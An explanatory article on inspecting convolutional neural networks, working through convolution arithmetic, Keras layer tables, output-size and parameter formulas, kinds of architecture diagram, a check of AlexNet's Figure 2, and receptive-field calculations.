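# Inspecting convolutional networks with architecture diagrams and pictures of learned filters

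## How a convolutional network works and what can be inspected in it

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image, or other data laid out on a grid, and passes it through a series of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. In many of those layers, the network slides small blocks of numbers across the input and computes how well each spot matches them. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the answers on a set of example images are mostly right. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) date the dominance of these networks to roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a design from language processing, have taken over since 2021.

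Two simple ways to inspect a trained convolutional network are to print or draw its list of layers and to plot the weights in its first layer as small pictures. Both are easy to misread without some knowledge of the network's parts.

### From pixels to a feature map

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, with larger numbers for brighter pixels. A 28 by 28 pixel scan of a handwritten digit is therefore 784 numbers. A colour image is a stack of three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image is therefore 3,072 numbers.

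A fully connected layer, the most obvious way to process these numbers, computes each output as a weighted sum of every input. The multipliers are called weights, and a large image requires a great many of them. Kira, in the Georgia Tech course *Machine Learning Applications*, gives the example of a 1024 by 1024 image, which has about a million pixels, so a single fully connected layer can need hundreds of millions of weights. The layer also takes the image as one long list, which does not record which pixels were neighbours.

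A convolutional layer avoids both problems with a filter (or kernel), a small block of weights, often only 3 by 3. The computation lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. The filter then moves along and the same sum runs again with the same weights. The plane of results is a feature map. For a 3×3 filter k with bias b on a greyscale image x, the output at row r and column c is

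y(r, c) = b + Σ x(r + i, c + j) · k(i, j), summed over i and j from 0 to 2.

### A convolution worked by hand

Kira's lecture has a filter for vertical edges that is small enough to work through on paper. Here it is next to two made-up patches of an image, one with a bright area on the left and a dark one on the right, the other the same brightness all over:

```
filter          patch with an edge      flat patch
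1   0  -1       200  200   50           200  200  200
2   0  -2       200  200   50           200  200  200
1   0  -1       200  200   50           200  200  200
```

The bias is zero in this example. On the patch with the edge, the top row gives 1·200 + 0·200 − 1·50 = 150. The middle row has the same pixels and doubled weights, so it gives 300. The bottom row gives 150 again, so the output is 600. On the flat patch, the left and right columns cancel in every row, so the output is 0. It would be 0 for a flat patch of any brightness because the nine weights add up to zero.

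Swapping the bright and dark sides changes the output to −600. A horizontal edge gives 0 again, because the left and right pixels of each row are equal. Real patches are less regular. The one Kira uses has rows (200, 150, 150), (100, 50, 100) and (25, 25, 10), and its output is 65. The filter detects only that the patch gets slightly darker towards the right.

Sliding such a filter over a whole image produces a map of its edges. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows this with an even smaller filter, two weights of 1 and −1 side by side, on a white image with a black band down the middle. The feature map is 1 along the edge from white to black, −1 along the edge from black to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the band is horizontal instead, the whole map is 0.

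At each position, the filter computes a dot product: it multiplies its weights by the patch's values, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Among all patches of the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared values), the one that matches the filter's pattern exactly has the largest dot product. A patch identical to the edge filter above scores 12, while a plain edge, with equal values in all three rows and scaled to the same length, scores about 11.3. A filter that reads pixels directly therefore acts as a template, and plotting its weights is useful because it shows which pattern scores highest. Li and colleagues use the same idea when they call first-layer filters "local image templates".

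A filter's output grows with contrast as well as with how closely the patch matches the template. If the brightness step in the edge patch is halved from 150 to 75, the output also halves, to 300. A large value in a feature map can therefore mean a close match, or a mediocre match in a high-contrast part of the image.

In mathematics, convolution rotates the filter by 180 degrees before multiplying, and the same operation without the rotation is called cross-correlation. Neural networks use cross-correlation, but it is still called convolution, for historical reasons according to Kira. Dive into Deep Learning argues that this does no harm because the weights are learned, so a layer that did rotate its filters would learn them already rotated and give the same outputs. Because the software doesn't rotate the filters, they can be plotted as stored. If it did, a stored edge filter would have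 its bright and dark sides swapped relative to the edge it responds to.

### The remaining parts, and training

A filter applied to a colour image has weights for all three channels, so a 5×5 filter has 75 weights, and the products from all three channels go into one sum. A layer normally has many filters. Each produces its own feature map, and the stacked maps become the channels of the next layer's input. If the first layer has six filters, every filter in the second layer is six channels deep. Because those six channels do not correspond to red, green and blue, filters beyond the first layer do not make readable pictures in the same way.

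Stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. A 3×3 filter fits into a 7×7 image at 25 positions with a stride of 1, and at 9 with a stride of 2. Padding is a border, usually of zeros, added around the input so that the filter can be centered on pixels at the edge. It can also keep the feature map as large as the image.

After the convolution, most networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. The example filter then passes on edges from bright to dark but drops edges from dark to bright, because −600 becomes 0. With a bias of −100, the strong edge still gets through at 500, but Kira's faint one falls from 65 to −35, which the ReLU turns into 0. A plot of the nine weights does not include the bias, so it cannot show how strong an edge must be to get through the ReLU.

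Pooling layers shrink the feature maps. The usual kind, max pooling, has no weights to learn. It divides each map into 2×2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, so a block with 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. Pooling also makes the network less sensitive to small movements. If a bird's beak moves by a pixel, the feature map shifts with it, but the pooled map may well stay the same. At the end of the network, one or more fully connected layers combine the features into a score for each possible answer.

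Training sets the weights and biases, which start out random. The procedure runs examples through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the textbook's example, a two-weight filter started from random values and was trained with only the striped image and the correct edge map. After ten steps its weights were 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that had produced the map. In a real network, the training data include a label for the whole image but no correct feature map for the first layer, so the first-layer filters change in whatever way improves the final scores.

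### The digit classifier

One small network can serve as an example throughout. It recognises handwritten digits, and Shaikh, in *Essentials of Deep Learning*, an online tutorial on visualising convolutional networks, uses it to demonstrate most of the common methods. PyTorch (2020), the project behind a widely used software library for neural networks, has practically the same design in a beginners' recipe, where the order of operations is easy to follow:

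1. The input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.
2. A convolutional layer applies 32 filters of 3×3, and a ReLU follows.
3. Another convolutional layer applies 64 filters of 3×3, each 32 channels deep, again with a ReLU.
4. Max pooling halves the height and width of the feature maps.
5. The network unrolls the maps into one list, and a fully connected layer turns the list into 128 numbers, with a ReLU.
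6. A last fully connected layer turns these into ten scores, one per digit.

Both versions also contain two dropout layers, which have no weights. During training, these layers set random values to zero so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

Plots of the classifier's filters show little detail. Its first layer has 32 greyscale filters of 3×3 pixels, whereas the first layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning for images, has 11×11 colour filters. But the classifier is small enough to check every number by hand, which makes plotting mistakes easier to find.

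The recipe ends with a test that feeds an image of random noise to the untrained network, which outputs ten scores. The network's architecture is complete at that point and every layer works, but the scores are meaningless because the weights are still random.

### Four things to look at

That test separates the architecture, meaning the fixed plan of layers, sizes and connections, from the weights that training sets. Activations and gradients exist only once the network has an input. Activations are the numbers each layer produces for a particular image. Gradients used for inspection usually describe how a score would change if each pixel of that image became slightly brighter.

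| What to look at | What it takes | In the digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The definition of the model | 32 filters of 3×3 in the first layer, 64 in the second |
| Weights | The saved values of the trained model | The nine numbers in each first-layer filter |
| Activations | The trained model, an input and a run through the network | The 32 feature maps for one particular handwritten 7 |
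| Gradients | All of that, plus a calculation backwards from the score | The effect of each of the 784 pixels on the score for "7" |

The word "gradient" can be confusing here because training uses gradients too. In the visualisation lecture of *Machine Learning Applications*, Kira stresses that inspection runs the same backward calculation as training but leaves the weights unchanged. Kira also lists robustness testing, which checks how well the network's answers hold up as image quality drops. This tests the network's behaviour and needs plenty of data.

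Teaching material tends to begin at the top of this table. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of visualisation tools, lists the architecture first among the things one can visualise. Shaikh classes plotting the architecture and plotting the filters as "preliminary methods", ahead of methods based on activations and gradients, and calls printing the model the simplest thing to do. In *Interpretability*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) start with the first-layer filters of AlexNet and three later networks, then turn to methods that require running images through a model.

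This order is practical because neither inspection requires any images or running the network. Someone who has received a model file without the training data, as can easily happen with medical scans, can still do both within minutes.

These views are easy to produce, but they are not necessarily informative. Shaikh motivates the subject with an old, possibly untrue story about a network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network sorted all 100 test photographs correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own trials. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. What could an inspector have concluded before those trials from only the network's list of layers and a plot of its first-layer filters?

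## Printing and drawing the architecture, and checking the result

In Keras, a popular Python library for neural networks, the command `model.summary()` prints a network's list of layers. The result is a layer table, which has a row for each layer with the shape of its output and its number of parameters (weights and biases). This is the table that Shaikh prints for the digit classifier, with an extra column for the arithmetic:

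| Layer | Output shape | Parameters | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d_1 (convolution) | 26 × 26 × 32 | 320 | (3 × 3 × 1 + 1) × 32 |
| conv2d_2 (convolution) | 24 × 24 × 64 | 18,496 | (3 × 3 × 32 + 1) × 64 |
| max_pooling2d_1 | 12 × 12 × 64 | 0 | |
| dropout_1 | 12 × 12 × 64 | 0 | |
| flatten_1 | 9,216 | 0 | |
| dense_1 (fully connected) | 128 | 1,179,776 | (9,216 + 1) × 128 |
| dropout_2 | 128 | 0 | |
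| preds (fully connected) | 10 | 1,290 | (128 + 1) × 10 |
| Total | | 1,199,882 | |

Keras prints the first shape as (None, 26, 26, 32). According to the tutorial site PyImageSearch, None stands for the batch size (the number of images the network processes at once), which is not yet set when Keras prints the table.

### Recomputing every row

Two formulas are enough to check the whole table by hand. The first gives the height or width of a layer's output:

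output size = (input size − kernel size + 2 × padding) / stride + 1

A lecture from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, gives the output-size formula in this form. The division gives the number of steps the filter can take before it reaches the far edge, and the 1 counts its starting position. Pooling layers follow the same rule, with the size of the pooling block as the kernel size.

The other formula gives the number of parameters, and it depends on the kind of layer:

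convolutional layer: (kernel height × kernel width × input channels + 1) × number of filters

fully connected layer: (number of inputs + 1) × number of outputs

The 1 in each bracket is the bias. Image size can change the parameter count of a fully connected layer, but not of a convolutional one.

All the printed numbers for the digit classifier are correct. The first convolution reduces each side of the image from 28 pixels to 28 − 3 + 1 = 26, and the second reduces it to 24. Pooling with 2×2 blocks and a stride of 2 gives (24 − 2)/2 + 1 = 12. The unrolled list has 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 values, so each of the 128 outputs of the next layer needs 9,216 weights and a bias.

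That fully connected layer has 98% of the network's parameters, so shrinking it would reduce the file size most. The two convolutional layers together have 18,816 parameters, less than 2% of the total. Of these, 320 belong to the 32 filters that can be plotted as pictures.

The output formula only gives a whole number if the filter's steps fit the input exactly. With an input of 10 pixels, a 3-pixel filter and a stride of 2, it gives 4.5. The notes for Stanford's CS231n, in a chapter reposted as *Convolutional Layer*, call such a setting invalid and warn that a library might raise an error, pad the input or crop it. Libraries often round instead, and because they don't all round the same way, the same plan can produce different networks. PyTorch rounds down. In an example that XiaXuehai (2018) posted on its forum, the formula gives 5.5 and the output is 5 pixels wide. Caffe, an older library,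 rounds pooling sizes up. A user in the thread *How to calculate layer output size?* expected 32 × 3 × 3 = 288 values at the end of a network but got 32 × 4 × 4 = 512, because Caffe's pooling layers turn a map 25 pixels wide into one 13 pixels wide, and the user had expected 12.

### Coding errors that the table does and doesn't expose

According to PyImageSearch, the flaws that such a check most often turns up are layers in the wrong order and wrong assumptions about the output size of a convolution or pooling layer. Here is what several mistakes would do to the digit classifier's table:

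| Mistake | Effect on the layer table |
|---|---|
| Padding of 1 in both convolutions | Outputs stay at 28 × 28; dense_1 has 1,605,760 parameters |
| Pooling between the convolutions instead of after them | dense_1 has 991,360 parameters |
| Pooling forgotten | dense_1 has 4,718,720 parameters |
| Images loaded in colour | conv2d_1 has 896 parameters |
| Biases switched off in the first layer | conv2d_1 has 288 parameters |
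| ReLUs forgotten | None |
| First-layer filters spread out with gaps, plus padding of 1 | None |
| Pixel values from 0 to 255 in use, but from 0 to 1 in training | None |

Mistakes in shape are easy to notice because they affect later layers. A convolution that is two pixels too wide changes every later size, and the parameter count of the first fully connected layer changes by hundreds of thousands.

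The forgotten ReLUs are more worrying. When a ReLU is set as an option of a convolutional layer in Keras, it has no row of its own. The table above therefore shows none, although the classifier uses three. Without them, the two convolutions would amount to a single convolution with larger filters, and the second layer would lose much of its purpose.

The filters with gaps are an example of dilation, a setting that spaces out a filter's weights so that they cover a wider area. Abbott (2024), in *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, gives a version of the output formula that includes dilation and rounding:

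output size = ⌊(input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel size − 1) − 1) / stride + 1⌋

Abbott counts the padding as part of the input. The half-brackets mean rounding down. A 3×3 filter with a dilation of 2 covers a 5×5 area with nine weights. On a 28-pixel image with a padding of 1, the output is 28 + 2 − 4 − 1 + 1 = 26 pixels wide, as before, and the parameter count is still 320. Someone has to print the layer's settings to find this mistake.

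The last mistake in the table isn't in the architecture at all, and the same goes for wrong labels or an unsuitable loss.

A network can do well on test images even if there is a mistake in its architecture. PyImageSearch points out that a network with its layers in the wrong order may still train and do reasonably well. The programmer then reports results for a design they never ran. *ReproBridge* (2026), a project on reproducing machine-learning papers, had AI agents compare papers with their code, and some of the contradictions they recorded were about architecture. In some cases the code ran and its numbers were compatible with the paper's, even though it used a different method from the one the paper described.

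To make the check a real test, the reader should work out the expected shapes and counts from the paper or the design, not the code, before printing the table. Someone who prints the table first and finds it plausible has learned very little. PyImageSearch recommends drawing the network after writing each block of convolution and pooling layers, so that a surprise has only a few possible causes.

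The last lines of the Keras table split the total into trainable and non-trainable parameters. The digit classifier has 0 non-trainable parameters. Freezing the first layer, so that training could not change its filters, would move 320 parameters to the non-trainable line.

### Kinds of diagram

A drawing can show how layers connect, which a table does poorly once a network has branches. But common types of diagram leave out very different information.

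In a stacked-block diagram, each layer's output is a box whose height and width show the size of the feature maps and whose depth shows the number of channels. This suits a plain chain of convolutions, because readers can see the maps shrink as the number of channels grows. The diagram omits most of what happens between the blocks, including activations and often padding. It also misleads readers about where the parameters are. In the digit classifier, 98% of them are in the connections between the last large block and a thin stick of 128 numbers, which the diagram shows only as a gap. Visualkeras, a Python package, draws these blocks directly from a Keras model, so the sizes come from the code.

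Box-and-arrow diagrams have a labelled box for each layer or group of layers. They are the natural choice for networks with branches, or with skip connections that carry a layer's output past the next few layers. Their weakness is that the author decides what to include. Abbott's main example is the figure in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which doesn't show the sizes of the data or the dimensions along which some operations work. Several implementations, including PyTorch's, also have biases where the paper doesn't indicate any. A parameter count would reveal them.

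Other tools generate the graph from code. Keras's `plot_model` draws a node for each layer with its input and output sizes. PyImageSearch runs it on a version of LeNet, a classic digit-recognition network. The first convolution has 20 filters and zero padding, so a 28 × 28 image becomes 28 × 28 × 20. Pooling reduces this to 14 × 14 × 20. A second convolution and another pooling layer give 7 × 7 × 50, which is flattened into a list of 2,450 values. Two fully connected layers reduce these to 500 and then 10.

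Such a graph is the best kind for debugging because nobody redraws it from memory. But a 5×5 filter with a padding of 2 and a 3×3 filter with a padding of 1 produce the same sizes, so their nodes look identical. The graph also leaves out parameter counts, so the layer table should go with it. The `show_layer_activations` option adds the activation functions, which would expose the forgotten ReLUs.

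TensorBoard, a tool from the TensorFlow library, also draws a model's graph and can fold groups of operations into one box. Netron draws the network from a saved model file without running any of the model's code, so it suits someone who has only the file. Clicking a layer shows settings such as kernel size, stride and dilation. However, many PyTorch files hold only the weights, so Netron can't draw the connections between layers.

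Graphs of large networks are hard to read. Kawada, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Code2Figure*, object that tools of this kind draw functions, classes or single operations, which often don't match the parts a researcher would use to explain the method. Abbott complains instead that graphs from TensorBoard and Torchview, a similar tool, lack the detail needed to rebuild the network. Both complaints can be true of the same graph, since it may have hundreds of nodes and still not show the padding used in its convolutions.

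Kawada and colleagues propose a system in which language models read the code and build a graph of the method's parts. Each part and connection links to the lines of code behind it, and a separate language model checks these links before the drawing starts. The system did better than ten alternatives on the team's own benchmark, with an AI model as the judge. For an inspector, the links matter more than the score because they let the reader check a single arrow against the code.

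In a formal notation, such as Abbott's neural circuit diagrams, every mark has a fixed meaning. Data flow from left to right, and things that happen in parallel are drawn one above another. Each dimension of the data has its own line, labeled with its length. Bold symbols mark components with learned weights, a plus sign marks a bias, and a number where a line enters a convolution gives the stride or dilation. Padding is usually implicit, but readers can infer it when the output length differs from the length the formula gives without padding.

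Abbott argues that such a diagram can work as a blueprint for code in any library, and supports this with diagrams of several well-known networks and matching code. These examples show that the notation can express the designs, but it would take a test with readers to show that people read it more accurately than an ordinary figure. The notation makes sense for a new kind of layer that somebody else has to implement exactly. For a plain network like the digit classifier, the layer table and a list of settings serve the same purpose without requiring anyone to learn new symbols.

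### How researchers draw and read these figures

Inspectors often have a figure from a paper but no code, so they need to know how far to trust the figure. Kawada and colleagues compared the figures in 550 papers with the released code, taking 50 papers from each of 11 conferences on computer vision, language, speech and machine learning between 2021 and 2026. Five researchers checked each claim in a figure against the paper and the code. They did not count omissions or simplifications as errors, and they counted a contradiction only when all five agreed.

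In 173 of the 550 figures (31.5%), at least one claim contradicted the code. The most common problems were a wrong operation (32), a wrong order of steps (28), a wrong input to a step (21) and a wrong connection (21). One figure shows a gradient being added where the code subtracts it. Another marks part of a network as frozen although the code trains it.

Only 14 of the figures contradicted the text of their own paper, so in most of the faulty cases a reader who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. The sample includes only papers with runnable code and a figure in a vector format, so the 31.5% rate may not hold for papers in general. A single wrong claim was also enough for a figure to count as faulty, and many of these claims have nothing to do with layer sizes. Even so, a published figure is not a safe substitute for the code.

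Many figures are hard to check because they contain few numbers. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, sampled 114 papers from eight conferences on language processing and machine learning and found 40 with a diagram of a neural network. Of these diagrams, 52.5% showed no dimensions, and fewer than half had labeled layers. None used an existing formal diagram language, and no two used the same set of graphical devices. One person coded the diagrams, and the sample left out computer vision conferences, where diagrams of convolutional networks are most common, so the study is weak evidence about those diagrams.

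Diagrams vary partly because authors draw them for different purposes. *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) lists several possible priorities, including the function of each part, the data, a worked example, the paper's new contribution, the code and the mathematics. A diagram that concentrates on the contribution may reduce the rest of the network to one box. Diagrams usually omit the loss function, even when its design took a lot of thought.

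Readers don't agree on what the drawings mean either. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) interviewed twelve people who work with neural networks, each for about an hour. Eight specialised in language and three in computer vision. The participants discussed how they make and use diagrams, commented on six examples from 2019 conferences, and sorted cards with reading tasks by importance.

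Some of the example diagrams draw a list of numbers as a row of circles, and participants disagreed about whether the number of circles shows the length of the list. Two read it as an exact count, one of them saying, "If you have four, it means you have four." Five thought the number meant nothing, and several would have looked in the text (one of them gave two different answers). This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to work out parameter counts from a picture.

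Agreement was low on almost everything else. Eight of the twelve participants put "understanding how the system works" among their most important tasks, and no other task got more than five votes. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.12 for the choice of tasks and 0.09 for which of the six diagrams people liked. Six participants liked one of the diagrams and the other six disliked it. The participants used 16 different drawing programs in total.

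Three of the twelve look at the diagram before reading any text, so errors in it do more harm. Most wanted the diagram to give an overview, and only two wanted it to include settings such as layer sizes, so leaving these settings out suits most readers.

The study interviewed only twelve people, all acquaintances of the research team, so it cannot show how common these opinions are. The interviewers also showed the diagrams without the accompanying papers and did not check whether the participants interpreted them correctly. But the sample was large enough to show that a row of circles is ambiguous, since that takes only two competent readers who interpret it differently.

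The interviews led to twelve guidelines. For convolutional networks, the guidelines recommend the usual three-dimensional blocks, with filter widths written as numbers. They also recommend drawing the pooling layers, or noting that there are none, because readers may assume a network has them.

The same team later tested whether papers that follow such advice are cited more. *Number and quality of diagrams in scholarly publications* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) examined all 195 long papers from ACL 2017, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 124 had a diagram of the whole system, and 119 of those diagrams showed a neural network. Papers whose diagram followed at least ten of the twelve guidelines tended to have more citations three years later. For example, 17 of 30 diagrams from the least cited quarter of papers had vague labels, compared with 5 of 30 from the most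 cited quarter.

This is a correlation, and careful authors probably write better papers as well as better diagrams. More importantly for an inspector, the study did not compare the diagrams with code, and a diagram can follow all twelve guidelines and still be wrong.

### Checking AlexNet's Figure 2

Figure 2 of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the paper that introduced AlexNet, shows how such a check works. It draws the network as stacked blocks in two rows because the network had to be split across two graphics cards. The caption gives the input size, 150,528, and the number of neurons in each of the eight layers. A neuron here is a single output value, so a convolutional layer has height × width × channels of them.

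The input is correct: 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. According to the text, the first layer then applies 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 with a stride of 4. The paper doesn't mention any padding at this point. The output should therefore be

(224 − 11)/4 + 1 = 54.25

pixels wide, which is impossible. An input of 227 pixels gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55.

The later layers support 55. AlexNet's pooling blocks are 3 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so a map of 55 shrinks to exactly 27 and then to exactly 13. With enough padding in the later convolutions to keep those sizes, the caption can be compared entry by entry:

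| Layer | Neurons in the caption | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253,440 | 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 |
| 2 | 186,624 | 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 |
| 3 | 64,896 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 |
| 4 | 64,896 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 |
| 5 | 43,264 | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 |
| 6 and 7 | 4,096 each | 4,096 each |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sum | 622,312 | 659,272 |

Only the first layer's count, 253,440, is wrong. No square feature map would produce it, because dividing it by 96 filters gives 2,640 positions, which is not a square number. A width of 54, for example, would give 54 × 54 × 96 = 279,936. But 2,640 is 55 × 48, and 48 is the number of first-layer filters on each graphics card, so somebody probably multiplied 55 by 48 by 96 instead of 55 by 55 by 96.

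The paper's abstract gives a total of 650,000 neurons for the whole network. The corrected sum of 659,272 differs from this by about 9,000, while the sum of the caption's own numbers differs by about 28,000. This weakly supports the explanation. A different version of the abstract, in the conference's online record, gives 500,000 neurons, so the published totals were not very consistent.

There are two usual ways to correct the input size. One is to use 227 × 227 images, as lecture slides from Georgia Tech and the CS231n notes do. The other is to keep 224 and add three pixels of padding in total, which also gives 55. The paper uses 224 consistently. It describes cutting random patches of that size from larger images, and a footnote gives this as the reason for the size in the figure. Padding that the paper left out by mistake would explain the other discrepancies, but not the number 253,440.

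Checking the original program would settle this. The Computer History Museum in California published it in March 2025, as Hsu (2025) announced in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Until then, according to eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*, the public repositories named AlexNet were recreations from the paper.

Neither error affects the network's results, because both are in a caption. The parameter formula provides a second check, and here the paper is more accurate. If each filter in the second, fourth and fifth layers takes input only from the channels on its own graphics card, the eight layers have 60,965,224 parameters in total, close to the paper's figure of 60 million. About 96% of them are in the three fully connected layers, much as in the digit classifier. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that each convolutional layer has no more than 1% of the parameters,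 but the third has 885,120, or about 1.5%.

### Different networks called AlexNet

Anyone who loads "AlexNet" from a library today is unlikely to get this network. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* defines a version with 64 filters in the first layer instead of 96, and the documentation mentions that it follows a later paper, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*. With an image size of 224 and padding of 2, the formula gives an output width of 55.25, which PyTorch rounds down to 55. In the forum thread *AlexNet Input Size*, a user noticed that "correcting" the image size to 227 in this version makes the first layer's output 56 pixels wide, so the pooling layer after it no longer fits exactly.

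Comparing total parameter counts would not reveal the switch. PyTorch's version has 61,100,840 parameters, only 0.2% more than the original, and both round to 61 million. The first row of the layer table shows the difference clearly, with 23,296 parameters in PyTorch's version and 34,944 in the original. A plot of the first-layer filters in PyTorch's version also has 64 images instead of the 96 in the paper.

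The textbook version in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* has 96 filters in its first layer, but it takes greyscale images and sorts them into ten classes. That layer has 11,712 parameters and no padding, so a 224-pixel image gives an output 54 pixels wide. A record of an "AlexNet" inspection should include the library, its version and the first row of the layer table alongside the name.

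## What the architecture settles about a trained model and what it leaves open

A correct layer table is enough to calculate some facts about a network, whatever its weights. The most useful of these is how much of the image can affect a unit (a single number in a feature map).

### Receptive fields

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. In the digit classifier, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch of 3×3 pixels. A unit in the second layer depends on 3×3 units of the first, whose patches overlap and together cover 5×5 pixels. A pooling unit then combines 2×2 units of the second layer, whose fields lie one pixel apart, so its own field is 6×6 pixels.

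Strides make the field grow faster. After a layer with a stride of 2, neighbouring units have fields two pixels apart, so every extra unit that the next filter covers adds two pixels instead of one. Several strides multiply. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for the width of the field after L layers with kernel sizes k and strides s:

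r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁, summed over l from 1 to L

Each layer adds its kernel size minus one, times the product of all earlier strides. Pooling layers count like convolutions, a ReLU adds nothing, and padding makes no difference to the width. For AlexNet, the calculation goes like this:

| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
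|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

The small 3×3 filters of the later layers each add 32 pixels, while the large 11×11 filters of the first layer add only 10.

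The last pooling layer produces a 6×6 map. Each unit's receptive field is 195 pixels wide, and the fields of neighbouring units are offset by 32 pixels. Together the fields span 195 + 5 × 32 = 355 pixels, although the image is only 227 pixels wide. The extra 64 pixels on each side come from padding in the later convolutions. For a unit in the corner of the map, only 131 × 131 pixels of the field, or 45% of its area, lie on the image.

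No choice of weights can make a unit respond to something outside its receptive field. If a network outlines tumours by classifying each pixel of a scan separately, and its final units have a field of 40 pixels, it cannot use the edge of an organ 100 pixels away. Classifiers like AlexNet avoid this limit because their fully connected layers combine all positions of the last map. In the digit classifier, the first fully connected layer acts like a filter 12 units wide on a map with a spacing of 2 pixels, so its field is 6 + 11 × 2 = 28 pixels, the width of the image.

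Calculating a receptive field requires each layer's settings as well as the layer table. For example, the wrong dilation in the digit classifier's first layer left the table unchanged, but it would widen the receptive fields of the later convolution and pooling layers by two pixels. In a network with branches, the receptive field is the largest of those calculated along each path, provided that the branches line up.

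Araujo and colleagues also compared the receptive fields of well-known networks with their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The field is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 3,039 in Inception-ResNet-v2, and accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of field size. But the networks also differ in depth, number of filters and much else. The researchers conjecture only that a large field is necessary for high accuracy, and stress that it is not sufficient.

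### Why the region that matters is smaller

The formula counts every pixel that can affect the unit at all, however slightly. Pixels near the middle have more influence because there are more routes from them to the unit. Take a single row of pixels and three layers of filters, each three weights wide, with every weight equal to 1. The field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from these pixels to the unit are

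1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions the numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this pattern approaches a bell curve as layers accumulate. They call the region with a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field, and use the standard deviation of the curve as its approximate radius. For n layers with stride 1, kernel size k and equal weights, that radius is

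√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With 3×3 filters, the effective receptive field has a radius of 2 pixels after 6 layers and 4 pixels after 24. The full receptive field grows from 13 pixels wide to 49, so the effective field covers a smaller share of it as layers are added.

The simplest version of the proof assumes a network without ReLUs, so Luo and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They set the gradient to 1 at the central output unit and 0 at all the others, then backpropagated it to the pixels. In untrained networks of different depths, the effective field grew as the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

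Training widened the effective field. In one of their networks, which labels the parts of street scenes, it grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. The full field is 505 pixels across, and the effective field after training still covered only about 7% of its area.

The gap is just as large in bigger networks. Araujo and colleagues calculated that ResNet-101 has a full field of 1,027 pixels, enough to cover an image 1,024 pixels wide. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) tested the network on 50 images of that size and found that half of the pixels' total contribution to the central unit came from 3.2% of the image, a square about 183 pixels wide. ResNet-152 has 51 more layers, but the share of the image was still only 3.9%. In a network with filters of up to 31×31, it was 43.2%.

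A wider effective field doesn't necessarily help. When the same researchers enlarged their network's filters from 13×13 to as much as 31×31, the share rose from 30.2% to 43.2%, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 83.02% to 83.07%. The gain was larger on a task that requires labeling every pixel.

The architecture therefore gives the effective field's outer limit and approximate shape, but its actual size depends on the weights. Relative sizes are easier to predict. According to *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), the effective field in a trained ResNet-50 roughly doubles from one stage to the next, as the stride of 2 would suggest. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) reports that networks simulating changes inside materials adapt their effective fields to the correlations in their training data.

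Measuring the actual size of the receptive field requires running the trained model and computing gradients, which should be checked to make sure they are not close to zero everywhere. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026), which deals with a different kind of network, describes a model that appeared to have a very local receptive field only because its gradient had almost vanished.

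### How connections affect what the filters learn

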